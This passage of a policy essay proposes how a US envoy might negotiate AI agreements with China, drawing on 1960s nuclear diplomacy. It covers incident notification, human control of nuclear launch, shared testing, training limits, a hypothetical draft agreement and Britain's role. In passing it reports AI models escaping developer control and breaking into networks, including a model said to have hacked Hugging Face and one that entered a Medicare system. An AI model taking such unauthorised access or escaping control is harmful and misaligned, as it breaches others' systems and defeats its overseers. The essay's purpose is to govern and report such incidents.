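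The missing articles should not be hard to write. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement of nine short articles, in which they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took about a month to draft a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, working from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. They adopted the convention that September.

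Each side could only partly check the other's compliance. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might discover the intrusion themselves and later work out when the Americans had learned of it. But they could not see an incident that stayed inside an American laboratory. Even the developer may not notice an incident at once. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among the main problems.

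The role of private companies is a more serious objection. Kennedy's government owned every American bomb, whereas today companies train the models and are usually the first to notice when something goes wrong. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a threshold works only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, California already requires developers to report loss-of-control events and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report. But companies send these reports to state governments, and legislators did not design either law to get a warning from Washington to Beijing within a day.

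China's rules also require rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to GCSP, and the Chinese government can probably get information from its companies more easily. The American side therefore has more domestic work to do, though it does have some power over its laboratories. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. The government could presumably also require a company to call when a model escapes.

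The envoy could leave chip controls out, as Greer did in September. Opposition at home would probably be mild. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns against enforceable limits on AI but accepts crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers.

An agreement this easy might not need a special envoy, since the Geneva delegates completed the 1963 hot line agreement without one. The argument for sending one is that the regular talks are slow. After the May summit, Bessent expected discussions with China on AI to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

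### Human authority over nuclear launch

An envoy would need to add detail to the 2024 Lima commitment on human control and get Trump to endorse it. Trump's aims are harder to tell, because only Bessent has described Trump's understanding with Xi on military AI. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders set no time frame and announced no arms control commitments. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

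The only existing draft is the single sentence from Lima. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces it to five years of unofficial talks that Brookings ran with Xiao's centre at Tsinghua. Brookings has an interest in claiming the credit, but an envoy who wanted a more precise sentence would do well to start with the people who attended those talks.

Neither government could check the other's compliance. This matters little while neither is known to want software that can launch missiles, but it would become a serious problem if one of them came to fear a surprise attack that killed its leaders, because that government would then have a reason to secretly automate its response.

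For this reason a joint statement seems more suitable than a binding agreement, and an envoy sent for another purpose could probably obtain one in a few days. The two governments could usefully add a definition of control. For example, they could say that a person with legal authority must give the order and must have evidence of an attack, not all of it from an AI system. That would cover early warning, which the Lima sentence left out. The armed forces on both sides may well refuse to describe their procedures in even that much detail.

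### Shared tests before release

Bessent expected the AI dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. China may also be interested. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted by the Center for American Progress, mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. But the two sides may want different things from a common standard. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent's hope in May of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then spreading them to the world, and interprets this as competition over norms.

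CCTV also set the condition that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met it, because the administration now runs what amounts to a licensing system for American laboratories. But the system is secret, so a Chinese negotiator cannot read its rules. American negotiators would have their own complaints. A column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia, which follows AI safety in China, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

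Each side could check the other's test results to some extent. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so American testers can repeat the tests. Chinese testers have less to examine because the leading American models are closed. Repeating a test later also does not prove that the developer ran it before release.

Critics also object that models change faster than treaties, and a testing agreement is the candidate most exposed to that problem. A list of tests agreed in March could be obsolete by September. The 1963 treaty aged well partly because the negotiators banned tests by place, regardless of the bomb's size or design, so new warheads did not make the text out of date. Similarly, the main text of a testing agreement could specify which harms developers must test for and who sees the results, and leave the tests themselves to an annex that specialists revise every few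 months.

Better drafting would not make AI safety methods more reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in November that current methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also found no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If two governments signed a common standard now, the public might trust the tests more than it should.

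This work calls for a standing group of specialists. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests one that starts with easy exchanges of information and moves on to technical cooperation. An envoy could set up such a group quickly, but two weeks would be too short to do its work.

### A limit on training large models

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter does not specify how to do this, so an envoy would have no draft agreement to bring to the talks.

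The leaders' wishes are a greater obstacle. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes hopefully that the American position depends on what China does, so a Chinese offer might change it. Khrushchev also changed his mind about a partial test ban, but he did so before Harriman left for Moscow.

A limit would also be very hard to check. A training run releases nothing like the debris of an atmospheric test. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also divide the training among several sites. To trust a limit, each side would need inspectors or recording devices in the other's data centres, which would bring back the old dispute over inspection.

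The envoy also could not set the disputed matters aside. A limit's effect on a country depends on how many advanced chips that country has, and American export controls partly determine how many China has. R Street would oppose any enforceable limit, and it names the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that also began as talk.

A sensible first step would be the Center for American Progress's smaller suggestion that the two governments define what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down. CCTV had called for a similar distinction between real threats and mere technological competition.

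People who want a training limit may object that a quick agreement on incidents would replace it, much as the partial test ban weakened the demand for a full one. The risk seems smaller here because a notification agreement would remove none of the danger, and each notice would give officials new evidence of it. But politicians could still cite the agreement as proof that they had dealt with AI. A fixed date for reviewing the agreement would give some protection, probably more than a promise of further talks like the one in the 1963 preamble.

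### Treaty or executive agreement

Kennedy needed 61 days after the treaty was initialled to get the Senate's consent. An American president can conclude an executive agreement on his own authority, have it take effect on signature and report it to Congress afterwards. The 1963 hot line agreement and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents were both executive agreements. China's cabinet, the State Council, can also approve minor agreements without ratification by the legislature.

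A treaty may be worth the delay because it would be politically harder for a later president to leave, and because the Senate hearings force officials to answer objections in public. The Joint Chiefs gave their support during that process in 1963, though they demanded concessions in return.

Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement would by itself require an AI company to report anything. Congress would have to pass a law, or the president would have to use existing powers. Most of the legal work for incident notification is therefore domestic, and an executive agreement is enough for the international part. The president should still brief congressional leaders of both parties before signing, because opponents will otherwise complain that he avoided the Senate.

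A training limit, by contrast, might require a treaty or an act of Congress. A 1961 law bars the executive from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without one or the other, though lawyers could dispute whether an AI model is an armament. Even if the law didn't apply, a president would need Congress to make the limit last.

### A hypothetical two weeks in Beijing

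This example is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed its text, team, instructions or timetable. In it, Trump and Xi have announced that an American envoy will go to Beijing in March 2027 to finish the rules for the incident channel. Beijing is suitable because the envoy can see Xi there, as Harriman could see Khrushchev in Moscow. It is also twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so the team can get answers overnight, as Harriman did.

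The American draft has seven articles. Its writers used *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries, in deciding what the articles had to cover. The study lists design choices such as who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, and what follows a report.

| Article | Hypothetical content | Likely dispute |
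|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | An AI system enters another party's government or essential networks without permission, or acts outside its developer's control, or someone steals the weights of a dangerous model | Whether incidents inside a laboratory count |
| 2. Notice | The government sends a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident, stating what happened, whether it is continuing and whether anyone intended it | The deadline |
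| 3. Contact points | Each side names one office, staffs it day and night and tests the line monthly | Which Chinese body answers |
| 4. Companies | Each side requires its developers to report to it within 72 hours, or at once if the system is still active | American companies' objections |
| 5. Response | The recipient acknowledges within six hours, keeps the notice confidential and may request technical data | Technical data |
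| 6. Annex and review | Specialists revise a list of examples every six months, and the governments review the whole text after a year | Few |
| 7. Duration | The agreement takes effect on signature, and either side may leave after 90 days' notice | Few |

Trump's term "super intelligence" would cause trouble in every article. The drafters can avoid this by stating in Article 1 that the English and Chinese terms refer to the same systems, whatever their ability.

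The team has ten people. Unlike Harriman's team, it includes a military officer, because the agreement is meant to stop armed forces from mistaking an accident for an attack, and because the president will want the Joint Chiefs' support afterwards.

| Function | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Envoy | Negotiates on AI alone, with direct access to the president |
| White House aide | Knows what the president will accept |
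| Treaty lawyer | Writes new wording on the spot |
| Lawyer for company regulation | Checks that Washington can carry out Article 4 |
| AI testing specialist | Judges whether the definition fits real models |
| Cyber incident specialist | Knows how long it takes to trace an intrusion |
| Military officer | Considers how a notice would look during a crisis |
| China specialist | Explains which Chinese officials can decide |
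| Interpreter | Compares the two texts word by word |
| Record keeper | Writes down every figure and confirms it with the other side the same day |

Companies are not on the team, because they would be negotiating the rules that bind them. Staff from the main laboratories are on call in Washington to warn the team if a deadline is impossible to meet.

The envoy's instructions are to seek notice of all three kinds of incident, including loss of control inside a laboratory. If the Chinese side refuses to report on its laboratories, the fallback is an agreement covering only incidents that reach beyond the developer's own systems and could affect the other country. This follows the reasoning behind the three-environment ban, since the other side has some chance of detecting these incidents for itself. The envoy must obtain a definition, a deadline and named offices. Any proposal about export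 controls, compensation or limits on development must go back to the president.

Chinese officials would probably want a phrase such as "as soon as possible" instead of a 24-hour deadline, and would dislike handing over technical data about Chinese models. American companies would not want to hand over their data either, so the likely trade is for the envoy to drop the request for data in return for the deadline, much as Harriman gave up a provision for peaceful nuclear explosions to get a withdrawal clause. Unlike Harriman, the envoy should avoid revealing early which of the two matters more.

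China might also ask for something harder to grant, a promise that neither side will use a notice as grounds for new trade restrictions. No president would accept this while Congress is pressing for tighter chip controls. The envoy might instead offer a sentence saying that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, which would address part of China's concern.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The envoy meets Xi, exchanges drafts and finds out whether incidents inside laboratories are negotiable |
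| 2 | The principals choose the full or the fallback version and set up a drafting committee |
| 3 | American specialists explain one real incident in detail and take questions |
| 4–5 | The drafters settle contact points and confidentiality while the principals discuss the definition |
| 6 | Both teams apply the definition to past incidents and rewrite it where they disagree |
| 7 | No session; Washington consults companies and the armed services |
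| 8–9 | The principals trade the technical data for the deadline |
| 10 | The principals meet privately about trade restrictions |
| 11 | Lawyers and interpreters compare the English and Chinese texts |
| 12 | Both capitals approve the text, and the White House briefs congressional leaders |
| 13 | Reserve |
| 14 | Signature |

The idea for the third-day briefing comes from the Center for American Progress, which wanted the Americans to open the September talks by explaining how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The schedule includes a reserve day because Harriman spent his last two days dealing with an unexpected dispute over Taiwan. Limiting the agreement to two governments avoids that dispute, since nobody else can apply to join.

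On the sixth day, the teams could imagine that the model in Australia's Medicare incident had entered a Chinese health service instead. The incident would count under Article 1, even in the fallback version. OpenAI would have up to 72 hours to tell Washington, and Washington another 24 to tell Beijing, so the warning would arrive within four days of the company's discovery, whereas the Australian government waited about three months. Four days is still a long time if Chinese officials find the model on the first day, so Article 4 requires an immediate report when the system is still active.

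Two weeks of talks looks feasible for the fallback version but optimistic for the full one. Either version would need perhaps two months of preparation, mostly to draft Article 4 with the companies and give the Chinese side the text in advance. If Chinese officials first see the definition on the opening day, the envoy will probably return with only another promise to keep talking.

### What Britain could do

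Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These are only principles, so an envoy does not yet have a draft to negotiate from. But the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, and those standards might supply part of a draft.

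Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Macmillan was an American ally rather than a broker, and he was useful because Kennedy listened to him and British officials had helped with the draft. Burnham has less influence on AI than Macmillan had on nuclear testing, since the leading AI companies are American and Chinese. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, concludes that Britain can lead but needs both countries on board.

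Britain's main asset is the institute's technical knowledge, which Burnham has offered to share with other countries. British officials could write the definition of an incident, test it on real cases and take it to Washington and Beijing separately, so that neither has to accept the other's wording. Having its own law to point to would help Britain, but Burnham's government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

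The G20 is a poor place to negotiate the text, because the Americans have asked it not to govern AI and twenty delegations would reopen every article. It would be more useful afterwards, for bringing other governments into an arrangement that the United States and China had already tried. Burnham may be tempted to save the agreement for his own summit, a temptation Macmillan resisted in 1963.
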